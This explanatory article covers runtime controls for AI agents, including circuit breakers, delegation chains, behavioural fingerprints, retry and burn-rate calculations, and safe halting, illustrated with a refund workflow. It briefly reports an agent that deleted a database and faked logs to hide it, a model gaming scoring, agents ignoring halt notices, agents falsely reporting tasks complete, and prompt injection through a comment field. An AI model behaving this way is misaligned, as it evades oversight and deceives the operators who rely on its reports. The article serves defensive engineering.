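# Circuit breakers, delegation-chain tracking and behavioural fingerprints as runtime safety controls for AI agents

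## What the three controls do and where they sit

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can call outside functions and act on the results. Companies give agents permission to do things like issue refunds, edit databases and send email. Runtime safety controls limit or watch an agent while it works, whereas training shapes the model beforehand. Circuit breakers, delegation chains and behavioural fingerprints are three such controls. A circuit breaker counts failures or other warning events and blocks further calls once the count passes a threshold. A delegation chain is the ordered record of who passed authority to whom, from the first person down to the agent that acts. A behavioural fingerprint is a statistical description of how an agent normally acts, which monitoring software compares with the agent's recent actions.

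Two of these names have other uses. "Circuit breakers" also refers to a training method (Zou et al., 2024) that alters a model's internal representations and does not count failures at runtime. "Fingerprint" can also refer to techniques for identifying which model produced a text, whereas a behavioural fingerprint describes what one deployed agent does.

### The agent loop and Alice's refunds

A language model only produces text. When an agent "calls a tool", the model writes a request and another program carries it out. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this cycle for a coding agent. Each time the model runs, it produces either a final answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If it requests a tool call, the surrounding program executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again.

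That surrounding program is the harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines it narrowly, as the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for all the machinery between the model and the world, including human oversight. The difference hardly matters for control, because under either definition ordinary code runs between the model's request and the tool's action and can block the request.

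Suppose Alice, who works in customer support at an online shop, has a backlog of refund requests and asks a planning agent to settle them. The planning agent reads the requests, decides which customers are owed money and passes the approved refunds to a billing agent. The billing agent calls a payment tool once for each refund.

A principal is the person, organisation or agent on whose authority an action is taken. Alice is the first principal here. She is the planning agent's principal, and the planning agent is the billing agent's immediate principal. The billing agent sends the payment tool a request and a credential, which is a token or key used to prove the agent's identity or authority. The credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. For example, it might allow refunds on existing orders but not payments to new accounts.

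If the payment service starts returning errors and the billing agent keeps retrying every refund, the circuit breaker controls whether the calls continue. It should trip, switching from allowing calls to blocking them, before the retries themselves cause damage.

Even when every call succeeds, the finance department may find a refund that nobody recognises. The payment log shows only the billing agent's credential. Without a delegation chain, there may be no way to trace the refund back to the planning agent or to find out whether Alice's request covered this customer.

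A behavioural fingerprint is meant to detect changes in an agent's behaviour even when its calls succeed and stay within its authority. Suppose a billing agent has looked up orders before paying them every working day for two months, then starts paying them without looking them up. Neither a failure count nor a permission check will register the change, because no call has failed or exceeded its scope. The fingerprint has to be computed from a baseline of past behaviour, which a new billing agent doesn't have.

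### Why the agent's cooperation cannot be part of the mechanism

Prompt instructions such as "stop after five failures", "act only for Alice" and "look up the order first" are the easiest way to add these controls, and they are useful but unenforceable. Microsoft explains why in its post on the Agent Control Specification, a format for writing rules that software enforces on agents. The instructions reach the model in the same stream as user input, retrieved documents, tool results and any text an attacker has inserted. If a customer types "the refund limit no longer applies" into a comment field, the model may give that text nearly as much weight as Alice's instructions.

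Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports an internal test in which the only safeguard was an instruction to the model to follow the rules. The test used 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 legitimate, and the violation rate was 26.67%. Microsoft describes this as more than one in four adversarial scenarios, which would be 12 of the 45, though 16 of all 60 gives the same percentage. The test is small, Microsoft offers the alternative to this approach, and the rate would probably change with a different model or a more patient attacker. Most of the attacks failed, so the instruction gives some protection, but not enough to enforce a payment limit reliably.

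The agent's account of its own work is no safer as an input. Ng and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted a database during a freeze on changes, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion. A circuit breaker that relied on that agent's reports would have counted no failures. They also cite a finding by the evaluation group METR that o3, an older OpenAI model, gamed the scoring in all 21 runs of one task despite clear instructions not to. The failure count therefore has to come from the payment tool's response, as received by the harness or another component outside the agent. The log behind a fingerprint also has to come from outside the agent.

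Ng and colleagues go further and argue that safety is a property of the surrounding system, not of the model. They write that training was "either irrelevant or counterproductive" in the failures they open with. That seems too strong, since a better-trained model might well have left the database alone. But the case for outside enforcement doesn't depend on that claim. A control that works only while the agent cooperates gives no protection when the agent is confused or hijacked, which is the situation the operator installed it for.

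### Inside the harness, at a gateway, at the tool

A control can stand at three points on the path from the model to the money.

A control in the harness has access to the most context. Microsoft's specification lists eight places in the loop where a rule can intervene: when the agent starts, when user input arrives, before and after each run of the model, before and after each tool call, at the final output, and at shutdown. For the refunds, the two around the tool call matter most, because code can refuse the call before it runs and check afterwards whether it failed. Only a control with this much context can detect that a credential has become unsafe during a session. Microsoft's example is a token for the chat service Slack, which is harmless when the agent posts a meeting summary but dangerous once it has read a confidential document.

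The drawback is that the controls sit close to the agent they control. In an example from Microsoft (2026), a loan assistant runs in the same process as four added components: an audit log, a rule checker, a list of allowed tools and a detector of rogue behaviour. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* classes this arrangement as application-layer middleware, not isolation by the operating system or the hardware. If the billing agent can run arbitrary code in the same process as its controls, it may be able to reach the payment service without passing the checks.

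Missing rules are also a risk. According to the same page, a rule checker with no rules loaded allows everything, and the dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". The checker correctly refuses when a check hits an error, but it doesn't treat an empty rule set as an error.

Under Microsoft's specification, checks keep no record of earlier calls, so the host program must pass in any history they need as a snapshot. A circuit breaker relies on a count of earlier failures, so anyone inspecting such an installation should ask which component keeps that count and whether it survives a restart.

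A gateway is a separate program between agents and tools. Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. A tool server sends the agent a list of tools with descriptions, the model picks one and fills in the arguments, and the server executes the request. *Securing MCP* points out that the protocol has no circuit breaker and no built-in step that decides whether a particular agent may make a particular call with those arguments at that moment. A gateway adds that step. It can also monitor traffic from many agents at once, so it can count failures across all of them. With a threshold of five failures per agent, ten billing agents can each make four failing calls to the same payment service, forty in total, without tripping a breaker. The gateway usually doesn't have the conversation, so it receives the amount of a refund and the customer's identity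 but not the comment field that prompted the refund.

The sidecar sits between these two placements. It is a second container that runs beside the agent's own and communicates with it over a local connection. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a Microsoft engineering post, recommends this placement for agents that run in containers. The sidecar is separate from the agent, but this only helps if the network also blocks the agent's direct route to the tool.

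The tool itself is the last of the places where a control can sit. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes a fleet-maintenance agent whose tools are narrow by design: some can only read telemetry, some can only run simulations, and those that change a vehicle's operation accept only reversible commands with capped values. The equivalent for Alice is a payment tool that rejects any refund larger than the original order, whoever requests it. A limit in the tool holds even when the harness and gateway have both failed. However, the tool has almost no information about why a call was made unless a delegation chain comes with it.

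Every call has to go through the control, wherever it sits. Ng and colleagues call this complete mediation, an old term from computer security. When calls bypass the control, the usual cause is a credential stored where the agent can read it. For example, if the billing agent can read a file containing the payment key, it can call the payment service directly, and even a perfectly configured breaker at the gateway will not register the call. Microsoft acknowledges on its limitations page that its software does not track which keys and tokens an agent holds or revoke them between tasks. It is safer for the harness or gateway to hold the payment key and attach it only to calls that have passed the checks.

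The three controls belong at different points. A circuit breaker must be able to both refuse a call and see the result, so it belongs in the harness or gateway. Something near the payment end should verify the delegation chain, because the billing agent's harness may belong to another team or company. A fingerprint can work from logs, outside the path of the call, but it then flags misconduct after the fact and relies on another mechanism to stop the agent. Ng and colleagues accordingly classify behavioural profiling as detection, permission gates as prevention and session termination as correction. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into stages and makes a similar distinction, with permission gates where the agent acts and anomaly detection where it reviews the outcome.

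### The OWASP list of agentic risks

Vendors tend to justify these controls by citing the Top 10 for agentic applications, which the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) published in December 2025. OWASP is a non-profit known for its rankings of web vulnerabilities. In its announcement, OWASP (2025) says early adopters had already experienced these risks, including false signals cascading through automated pipelines. The definitions below mostly follow TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. The last column gives the countermeasure for each risk from Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*.

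| Code | Risk | In short | Microsoft's countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Goal hijacking | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do | Classifier of intent |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse | The agent uses its tools in harmful ways | Restricted tool access |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent reuses, escalates or leaks inherited credentials | Cryptographic identity, trust scores |
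| ASI04 | Supply chain | Compromised tools, prompts or plugins alter behaviour | Signed plugins |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent runs unsafe code without isolation | Privilege levels, resource limits |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Planted content steers later behaviour | Majority vote across models |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Unauthenticated messages allow spoofing | Encrypted protocol between agents |
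| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One agent's errors spread to connected agents | Circuit breakers, reliability targets |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | People over-trust an agent | Approval by several people |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent acts maliciously | Isolation, decaying trust, kill switch |

Four rows concern the three controls directly. Circuit breakers are for cascading failures. *Securing MCP* describes a case close to Alice's, in which an agent retries aggressively against a failing server until downstream services collapse. Delegation chains are relevant to identity and privilege abuse, and also to spoofed messages between agents if the agents sign what they pass on.

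Behavioural fingerprints are meant to identify rogue agents. The countermeasures Microsoft lists for rogue agents mostly deal with an agent after it has been identified, and identifying it is harder. TechRepublic defines rogue agents as acting maliciously "while appearing legitimate", so the agents that matter most may be those that depart least from the behavioural baseline.

The mapping shows only that some component addresses each category of risk. On its *Agent Governance* package page, Microsoft claims to cover all ten risks, but it states on its limitations page that the software does not detect indirect prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads), an obvious way to hijack an agent's goal. The software also does not connect a series of permitted actions that add up to a harmful one. For example, an agent allowed to read the customer list and post to Slack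 can post the list to a public channel. Only a test on the actual installation can show whether a given attack fails.

### The Agent Governance Toolkit

The software behind these claims is Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source package released in April 2026 under the permissive MIT licence. It implements all three controls and has published settings, and many of the default values discussed below come from it. The Toolkit launched with seven parts. One of them, Agent SRE (short for site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running), contains the circuit breakers. Another, Agent Mesh, handles identity between agents and gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1,000, which summarises its past conduct and helps determine what it may do next. In Agent Mesh's delegation chains, an agent can pass on only permissions it holds itself. In mosiddi's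 example, a parent agent with permission to read and write can give a child agent permission to read.

Microsoft's figures suggest that these controls add little delay. The company puts one rule check at under 0.1 milliseconds for an agent in a single process. When agents on different machines verify each other's identity, as the planning and billing agents might, it expects each exchange to take 5 to 50 milliseconds, which is too short for a customer waiting for a refund to notice.

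Microsoft labels the Toolkit a public preview and warns that its interfaces may change before general release. It grew from seven packages at the announcement to nine in mosiddi's description of version 3.0.0 about a week later, and the package page now lists version 4.0.0. The document that defines the circuit breaker, Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), is still marked "Draft", and some of the settings it lists are placeholders that no code yet uses. The default values in these documents are therefore evidence of what Microsoft's engineers thought reasonable at the time of writing. Anyone installing the Toolkit or auditing an installation should read the values from the version that is running.

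## Deciding when a circuit breaker trips

Michael Nygard brought the circuit breaker into software design with *Release It!* (2007), a book on keeping large systems running. The name and terms come from the household device that cuts the current before the wiring overheats. A closed breaker lets calls through, as a closed circuit lets current flow, and a tripped breaker is open.

In ordinary software, a breaker protects a failing service from further calls and keeps callers from waiting for responses that won't arrive. With an agent, the caller itself may be at fault. Alice's breaker has to handle both a payment service that is down and a billing agent that misuses a working one. A rule that works well for the outage can miss the misuse completely.

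### How retries multiply

Programs usually retry a failed call, which helps when the fault is brief but does harm when the service is overloaded. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's book on running large services, describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. The server rejects 100 of them, and a second later the callers send those 100 again on top of the usual 10,100. The server then rejects 200, then 300, and may eventually crash and shift its load to other servers.

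Retries multiply when several layers of software each retry failed calls. In Google's example, the backend, the frontend and the code in the web page each make up to four attempts (one call and three retries). One click can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on a database that was already failing from overload.

Alice's refunds pass through similar layers. Suppose the payment library attempts each call four times, the billing agent's harness runs the library four times before it reports an error, and the planning agent hands the refund over four times. One refund then produces 64 payment calls. The billing agent's model could add a fourth layer, because it reads the error message and may decide to try again. If it also made four attempts, the total would be 256. The extra attempts may differ from one another. In *Algorithmic Circuit Breakers*, an opinion piece for engineers, Ugbomeh (2026) warns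 of "creative retries", in which an agent changes its tools and arguments until something succeeds.

The breaker's position therefore affects how many calls get through before it trips. A breaker right beside the payment tool, counting every attempt, can trip after five calls. A breaker above all three software layers counts only one failure per refund, after 64 attempts, so the same threshold of five lets 320 calls through. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a guide for cloud developers, points out that the retrying code also has to recognise a refusal from the breaker and stop retrying. Google recommends capping retries, for example at 60 a minute for each running program, and not retrying malformed requests, since those will never succeed.

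### Counting failures

The simplest rule is to trip the breaker after a set number of consecutive failures, with any success resetting the count. Agentic, a software library for building agents, trips the breaker after three consecutive failures of one tool. AWS's *Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* gives the examples of tripping after five consecutive timeouts or when half of all calls within 60 seconds return errors.

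The Toolkit's draft specification has a more forgiving counter. Each failure adds 1, each success subtracts 1, the count cannot go below 0, and the breaker trips at 5. Microsoft's draft is inconsistent, though, because its configuration table describes the threshold as "Consecutive failures before OPEN". The worked example doesn't show which rule is intended, because its five failures in a row would trip the breaker under either one.

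A short test can show how a breaker's counter treats successes. The test replaces the payment tool with a dummy that repeatedly fails twice and then succeeds once. The Toolkit's counter goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5 and trips the breaker on the eleventh call. A rule that counts only consecutive failures never trips it on this pattern, although two thirds of the calls fail. A counter that ignores successes trips it on the seventh call.

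How long the breaker takes to trip depends on the share of calls that fail. Let p be the probability that a call fails and q = 1 − p the probability that it succeeds, and assume for now that the calls are independent. Write h₀ for the expected number of calls needed to raise the count from 0 to 1. Successes leave the count at 0, so h₀ = 1/p. From a count of k, a success drops the count to k − 1, and it then has to climb two steps:

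hₖ = 1 + q(hₖ₋₁ + hₖ), which gives hₖ = (1 + q·hₖ₋₁)/p

At a 50% failure rate the five steps take 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 calls, or 30 in all. At 20% they take 5, 25, 105, 425 and 1,705, or 2,265 in all.

For the strict rule, let Eₙ be the expected number of calls before n failures in a row, p the chance that a call fails, and q = 1 − p. After n − 1 failures in a row, the next call either completes the run or resets the count to zero, so Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + q·Eₙ, which gives Eₙ = (Eₙ₋₁ + 1)/p. For n = 1 to 5, Eₙ is 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62 calls at a 50% failure rate, and 5, 30, 155, 780 and 3,905 calls at 20%.

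| Share of calls that fail | Expected calls before a trip, Toolkit's counter | Expected calls before a trip, five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| 50% | 30 | 62 |
| 20% | 2,265 | 3,905 |
| 10% | 83,030 | 111,110 |
| 5% | 2.9 million | 3.4 million |
| 1% | 9.8 billion | 10.1 billion |

Both rules respond quickly to a total outage but barely respond to a partial one. If the billing agent makes 1,000 payments a day and one in five fails, the Toolkit's counter, with its default threshold of 5, takes more than two days on average to trip, and about 450 refunds fail in the meantime. A threshold of 3 reduces the average to 135 calls. On a healthy service with a 1% error rate, it would still cause a false alarm only about once in a million calls, so the default looks too high for this tool.

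But real failures are rarely independent. A network fault produces a cluster of them, which trips the breaker sooner than the table shows and makes false alarms more common. If every second call fails instead, the count goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and the breaker never trips.

A failure rate over a window handles partial failures better. A breaker that checks payments in blocks of 50 and trips if at least 5 in a block have failed would trip on about 98% of blocks at a 20% failure rate, and on about one in 7,000 at 1%. AWS's example threshold of half the calls in 60 seconds usually wouldn't trip at a 20% failure rate. Any rule based on a percentage also needs a minimum number of calls, because if the only call in a minute fails, the failure rate is 100%.

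Microsoft's cloud guide recommends resetting the failure count at intervals so that occasional errors don't add up. The Toolkit's draft has no such reset, so four failures on Friday evening and one on Monday morning would trip the breaker, even if the system was idle all weekend. Slow failures can delay a trip. According to Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker for Event Sink Delivery*, a design note on sending the Toolkit's logs to outside systems, five failed deliveries should trip that breaker within 10 seconds. But each delivery has a default time-out of 10 seconds, so five that hang one after another would take 50 seconds.

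### Which failures count, and against whom

The Toolkit's specification assigns one breaker to each agent, which works poorly with a failure counter that falls on success. Suppose the billing agent looks up each order before paying it, as Alice wants, and the lookups succeed but the payments all fail. If the harness reports every tool call to the breaker, the count keeps alternating between 0 and 1, and the breaker stays closed although no customer gets any money. An agent that skipped the lookups would trip the breaker after five failed payments.

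To avoid this, the harness can report whole refunds instead of tool calls, so that each failed refund counts once, or each tool can have its own breaker. AWS recommends a breaker on every external dependency, including those that have never caused an incident. If all the agents share the payment tool's breaker, it also trips when ten agents each stay one failure below their own thresholds.

When agents share a circuit breaker, one faulty billing agent that sends malformed requests could trip it and cut off nine healthy ones. The system should therefore sort errors by cause before counting them. A failure should count against the tool if the payment service is unavailable, and against the agent if the service rejects a request because the amount is missing. A correct refusal, such as "this order was refunded yesterday", may count against neither, though an agent that receives dozens of them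 probably has something wrong with it.

Microsoft's cloud guide also suggests weighting errors by type. A breaker might trip after fewer outright service failures than time-outs, and it can trip at once when an overloaded service returns a response telling callers to retry in a few minutes. The guide also warns against using one breaker for several independent providers. If the payment tool uses two banks and one is down, a single breaker either keeps sending refunds to that bank or blocks refunds through the working one.

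A breaker can also cover a whole workflow, in this case the planning agent and the billing agent together. That makes sense when one agent's output is useless or harmful without the other's. A breaker that covers all of a company's agents is suited to faults they share, such as a leaked credential or a bad model update. It is a poor response to a broken payment service, because it also stops agents that never make payments.

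### Error budgets and burn rate

A service that steadily fails one call in twenty will rarely trip a counter. Engineers who run large services track this kind of failure with an error budget. The operator sets a target, for example that 99.5% of refunds succeed over 30 days, and the budget is the remaining 0.5%. Google Cloud expresses the budget as a number of events, calculated by multiplying one minus the target by the number of events in the period. If the billing agent handles 10,000 refunds in 30 days, 50 can fail before the budget is used up.

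The burn rate measures how fast the failures use up the budget:

burn rate = (share of events that fail) ÷ (1 − target)

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days. According to Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, it lasts 15 days at a rate of 2 and 3 days at a rate of 10. With a 99.5% target and 1 error in 1,000 events, the burn rate is 0.001 ÷ 0.005 = 0.2, so the billing agent would use a fifth of its budget over the month.

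Google recommends, as a starting point, paging an engineer when the burn rate exceeds 14.4 over one hour or 6 over six hours, and opening a ticket when it exceeds 1 over three days. A burn rate of 14.4 uses 2% of a 30-day budget in one hour (0.02 × 720 hours = 14.4). Google pairs each window with a shorter one, such as five minutes for the one-hour window, so that the alert stops soon after the errors do.

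Suppose 5% of refunds start to fail. The burn rate is then 10, and the six-hour rule pages someone after about 3.6 hours, whereas the Toolkit's counter would need 2.9 million calls on average to trip. In a total outage, the counter is faster. It stops the agent after five failing calls, while the one-hour rule takes a little over four minutes, during which an agent that sends one refund a second makes about 259 failing calls. An operator who wants to catch both kinds of failure needs both the burn-rate rules and the counter.

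Burn rates are also unreliable when there is little traffic. In Google's example, a service with a 99.9% target receives 10 requests an hour, so one failed request uses 13.9% of the month's error budget. (Google calls this a burn rate of 1,000, but the 10% error rate divided by the allowed 0.1% is 100.) One remedy is to monitor related services as a group. Another is to send artificial requests, although these can hide a problem by succeeding while real users get errors.

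Some thresholds are impossible to reach. An agent with a 90% target has a burn rate of at most 10, even if everything fails, so an alert set at 14.4 will never fire. Ugbomeh's sample code has a similar flaw. It halts an agent when a risk score reaches 0.80, but the score can't exceed 0.75 unless the code detects secrets, and detected secrets halt the agent whatever the score.

In June 2026, the Toolkit's draft specification computed burn rate with a formula whose units did not match. It divided the share of failing events by the error budget per second. For a 99.5% target over 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, that budget is 0.005 ÷ 2,592,000, so the result was 2,592,000 times too large. One error in 1,000 events gave 518,400 instead of 0.2. The draft's own example, 5 errors in 100 events, should have given 10, but the draft printed about 25.9 million with the comment "budget consumed almost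 instantly". The default critical alert was set to fire when the burn rate over 24 hours reached 10, so a single error would have set it off unless the agent had handled more than 51.8 million events that day.

The draft's rule for an exhausted budget has the same kind of problem. Every failure adds 1 to the amount consumed, and the budget runs out at 0.005, so the first failure exhausts it. The draft seems to compare a count of failures with a percentage. Datadog, a monitoring company, notes that "error budget" can mean a percentage, a number of requests or an amount of time.

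By default, an exhausted budget only sends an alert, but the combined example in Microsoft's *Agent Reliability Engineering*, a tutorial for the Toolkit, sets it to open the circuit breaker. Taken literally, the draft would then isolate an agent at its first failed task. The tutorial's sample output contradicts the draft, since it shows five failures consumed and the budget marked as not exhausted.

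The running code may differ from the draft, and Microsoft may have corrected either one since June. An installer can check by recording 999 good events and 1 bad one against a 99.5% target in a test copy. The burn rate should be 0.2. If it is 518,400, the mismatch is still there. The same test shows whether one failure marks the budget as exhausted.

### Loops and spending limits

An agent can go wrong without a single failed call. Suppose a faulty prompt template omits the order number. The billing agent searches for the order, gets a valid list of the wrong orders, rephrases the search and gets another valid list. None of these calls fails, so the failure count doesn't rise. tianpan.co (2026), an engineering blog, notes that availability, response time and error rate can all look healthy while one session uses ten times its expected tokens, the units of text that companies charge for when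 they sell access to language models. Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, the package page for this part of the Toolkit, warns that runaway loops "burn $10K in minutes". The page cites no incident to support that figure, so the figure is a poor basis for setting a limit.

The most direct loop detector counts identical calls. The harness records each call's tool name and arguments during a run and trips the breaker when the same combination appears, say, three times. This catches an agent stuck on one request. It raises a false alarm when an agent has good reason to repeat a call, such as to check whether a pending refund has cleared, so such tools need a higher limit. It also misses the rephrased searches, because changing one word makes a new combination.

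The Toolkit's tutorial uses a looser measure of repetition, the entropy of an agent's recent actions. Entropy is 0 when every action is the same and rises as the actions become more varied. The tutorial's example flags anything below 0.3 as a possible loop, which, in bits, means about 95% of actions are identical. This check would miss an agent that alternates endlessly between two actions, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but it might flag a billing agent that spends an afternoon paying approved refunds.

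Counting calls since the last progress avoids both problems. For Alice, progress means a refund that the payment service has confirmed. If each refund normally takes two calls, the harness could trip the breaker after ten calls without a new confirmation, whatever the calls were. Someone has to define progress for each kind of work, and for open-ended research there may be no good definition.

Fixed limits on a run are cruder but need no such definition. Ugbomeh's sample limits are 120 seconds, 25 tool calls and 50,000 tokens. If each refund takes two calls, the 25-call limit allows only twelve refunds, so a backlog of forty would trip the breaker even if nothing was wrong. Alice would do better with a limit per refund, or one based on the length of past runs.

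An installer should also check that something updates the value each limit is compared with. In Ugbomeh's sample, neither the code nor the integration instructions add to the token count, so anyone who copies it gets a token limit that cannot trip. The sample checks the time only before a tool call, so if a call hangs for an hour, the 120-second limit cannot trip until the call returns.

Spending limits work in much the same way. The tutorial's example allows $2 per task, $50 a day per agent and $5,000 a month for the whole organisation. It slows an agent down at 85% of its daily limit ($42.50) and stops it at 95% ($47.50). The software checks an estimated cost before each task and records the actual cost only afterwards, so one badly underestimated task can overshoot every limit.

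The tutorial's combined example also links the spending limit to the breaker incorrectly. When an agent reaches the stopping point, the code records one failure, with a comment that this trips the circuit breaker, but the example's threshold is five failures. This situation needs a separate command that forces the breaker open, like the one in the draft specification.

These limits cover the cost of running the agent but not the money it pays out. The billing agent could send a $10,000 refund while using a few cents' worth of tokens, so Alice's company needs a separate cap on refunds, preferably in the payment tool.

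### Calls that succeed and still do harm

A payment service can report success but return an empty or wrong result. *Agent SRE* describes a dashboard that shows "HTTP 200, all green" after an agent has approved a fraudulent transaction (HTTP 200 is the web's code for success). Under the Toolkit's counting rule, a false success is worse than an uncounted call because it subtracts 1 from the failure count. If the payment service alternates between errors and empty "successes", no refund goes through and the breaker never trips.

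The harness can catch some of this by checking the content of each response before it records a success. A valid refund response should contain a confirmation number, the right order and the right amount, and the harness can record anything else as a failure. Some tools don't allow such a simple test, because whether a response is valid depends on the request. An empty list is a fault when the agent looks up an order that exists, but it is a valid result when the agent searches for complaints about a new product.

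Wrong results also build up over a task. According to tianpan.co, an agent that gets each step right 85% of the time completes a ten-step task correctly about 20% of the time (0.85^10 ≈ 0.20). All ten tool calls may report success even when the task fails. The Toolkit's draft includes measures of task success and invented facts, which could reveal the problem. However, another language model judges whether facts are invented, and it makes mistakes, so it is safer to use its verdicts to alert someone than to trip the breaker directly.

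A breaker that needs more than one event to trip will not stop a harmful action that works the first time. The draft specification does let a single event trip the breaker. It puts policy violations in its highest severity class, which calls for paging someone and opening the breaker. A spike in tool failures ranks two classes lower and does not create an incident at all. But a rule has to detect the violation, and if the action has already gone through, the breaker can only prevent the next one.

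Ugbomeh proposes that the breaker pause a run before the agent makes a payment, changes access rights or deletes data, until a person approves the action. This is in effect a permission check, and it is the only kind of rule described here that would stop a first wrong refund. If the billing agent sends $9,000 to the wrong customer and the payment service accepts it, the failure count stays at zero, so a rule based on that count would not trip the breaker.

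## Halting an agent safely and letting it resume

A tripped breaker blocks an agent's next call but doesn't finish or undo work already under way. Suppose the billing agent has just sent an $80 refund for order 1042 when its breaker trips. The payment service accepts the refund, but the agent is stopped before it can mark the order as refunded, so the shop's records still show $80 owed. If another agent or Alice works from those records the next morning, they will send a second refund and the customer will receive $160 in total.

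### The order of a halt

The first step is to block new calls, because every later step takes time and the agent could keep paying refunds meanwhile. The harness or gateway has to refuse the calls rather than rely on the agent to stop. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, sent halt notices to agents in the middle of a routine server check. Two older OpenAI models carried on in all 40 trials, including 20 in which they acknowledged the notice. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also an older model, stopped 80% of the time. In a separate test on six models, the agent stopped in all 120 trials when the harness ended the loop as the notice appeared, but only 23% of the time when the harness left stopping to the agent. Newer models may comply more often.

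Some calls may already be under way when the agent is halted. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that a local controller cannot guarantee it will cancel a request that a remote service has accepted. Withdrawing the agent's credential may not stop the request either. The payment service can still refuse to send the $80 if it checks authority again just before paying, but if it checks only when it accepts the request, the money goes out anyway. Until someone knows whether the payment was made, the harness should record the refund as "outcome unknown", not as failed.

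Looking up the payment doesn't always show whether it is safe to retry. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents on simulated services that sometimes timed out. Six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated a request in only 0.5% of episodes when it had gone through and just the reply was lost, because they checked before retrying. They duplicated it in 56% of episodes when the request was still in transit, because the same check found nothing.

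Waiting before the lookup works if the service has a known maximum delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a two-minute wait let 99% of Li's episodes finish with every action done exactly once. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, only 84% did, even with a one-hour wait.

The third step is to save the agent's state and logs. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends taking a snapshot of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations, then applying a policy that denies all actions to its credentials, then notifying dependent workflows. AWS warns against stopping only the process, because the agent can then restart with the same identity and permissions. But the recommended sequence doesn't block calls during the snapshot. If the snapshot takes 30 seconds and the agent sends one refund a second, 30 more refunds go out. A circuit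 breaker opened before the snapshot blocks those calls.

The harness should then alert someone, giving the order number, the amount, the request's identifier and the calls whose outcome is unknown. The harness should write this alert rather than the agent, because Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something.

Finally, work that depends on the halted agent needs another route, so the planning agent should queue refunds for Alice's team instead. Microsoft suggests that a breaker can also record refused requests and replay them after recovery. Replaying refunds is risky because a colleague may already have paid some of them by hand. The fallback's reply also must not look like success, or another agent may email customers that their money is on its way.

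The Toolkit has a kill switch for ending an agent altogether. In Microsoft's draft specification *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), the switch tries to hand unfinished steps to a substitute agent and marks them for undoing if the handoff fails. The handoff needs to identify the steps whose outcomes are unknown, or the substitute will pay order 1042 again.

The switch relies on a callback, a piece of code that stops the agent and has five seconds to do so by default. If the callback is missing, crashes or runs out of time, the log shows `terminated = false` and the agent may still be running. The draft still removes the agent from the switch's register, so a second attempt would apparently find no callback to run. Operators should treat `terminated = false` as an emergency and have another way to stop the agent, such as shutting down its container.

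### Making a repeated request harmless

An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request. If the payment service has already paid a refund under a given key, it returns the original result and sends no more money. Whoever cleans up after the halt can therefore resend the $80 refund with its original key. The customer is paid only once, whether or not the first request went through, and the order can then be marked as refunded.

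When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key on the retry, for example by adding "-retry1".

It is safer for the harness to create the key and attach it to every attempt. One key per approved refund works well. A key per order would block a legitimate second partial refund, and a key per attempt would give no protection.

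Restoring an agent from a saved checkpoint can stop the keys from preventing duplicate payments. The restored agent has no memory of a payment made after the checkpoint, so the model may repeat it under a new reference number. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a point before a payment. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The test was small and used one model, but none of the 12 agent frameworks they surveyed guaranteed that a tool call would take effect only once.

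The keys should therefore be kept in a log that a restore doesn't rewind. *Janus* (2026) describes a coordinator that writes each record before it acts, so it can resume from the log after a crash at any point. For Alice, the log would contain "refund order 1042, $80, key R-5531" before the payment call starts. If an entry has no result beside it, someone needs to check that refund.

Keys can also expire. If the payment service deletes them after 24 hours, it will treat a refund interrupted on Friday and retried on Monday as a new payment. After a long halt, someone should check the payment records before resending anything.

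### Undoing completed steps

The saga pattern is a way to recover from a job that stops partway through. It splits the job into steps and pairs each one, where possible, with a compensating action that reverses its effect. If a step fails for good, a coordinator runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent. Alice's refund might look like this:

| Step | If the job stops after this step |
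|---|---|
| 1. Mark the order "refund pending" | Remove the mark |
| 2. Send the payment | Go on to step 3 |
| 3. Mark the order "refunded" | Go on to step 4 |
| 4. Email the customer | Nothing left to do |

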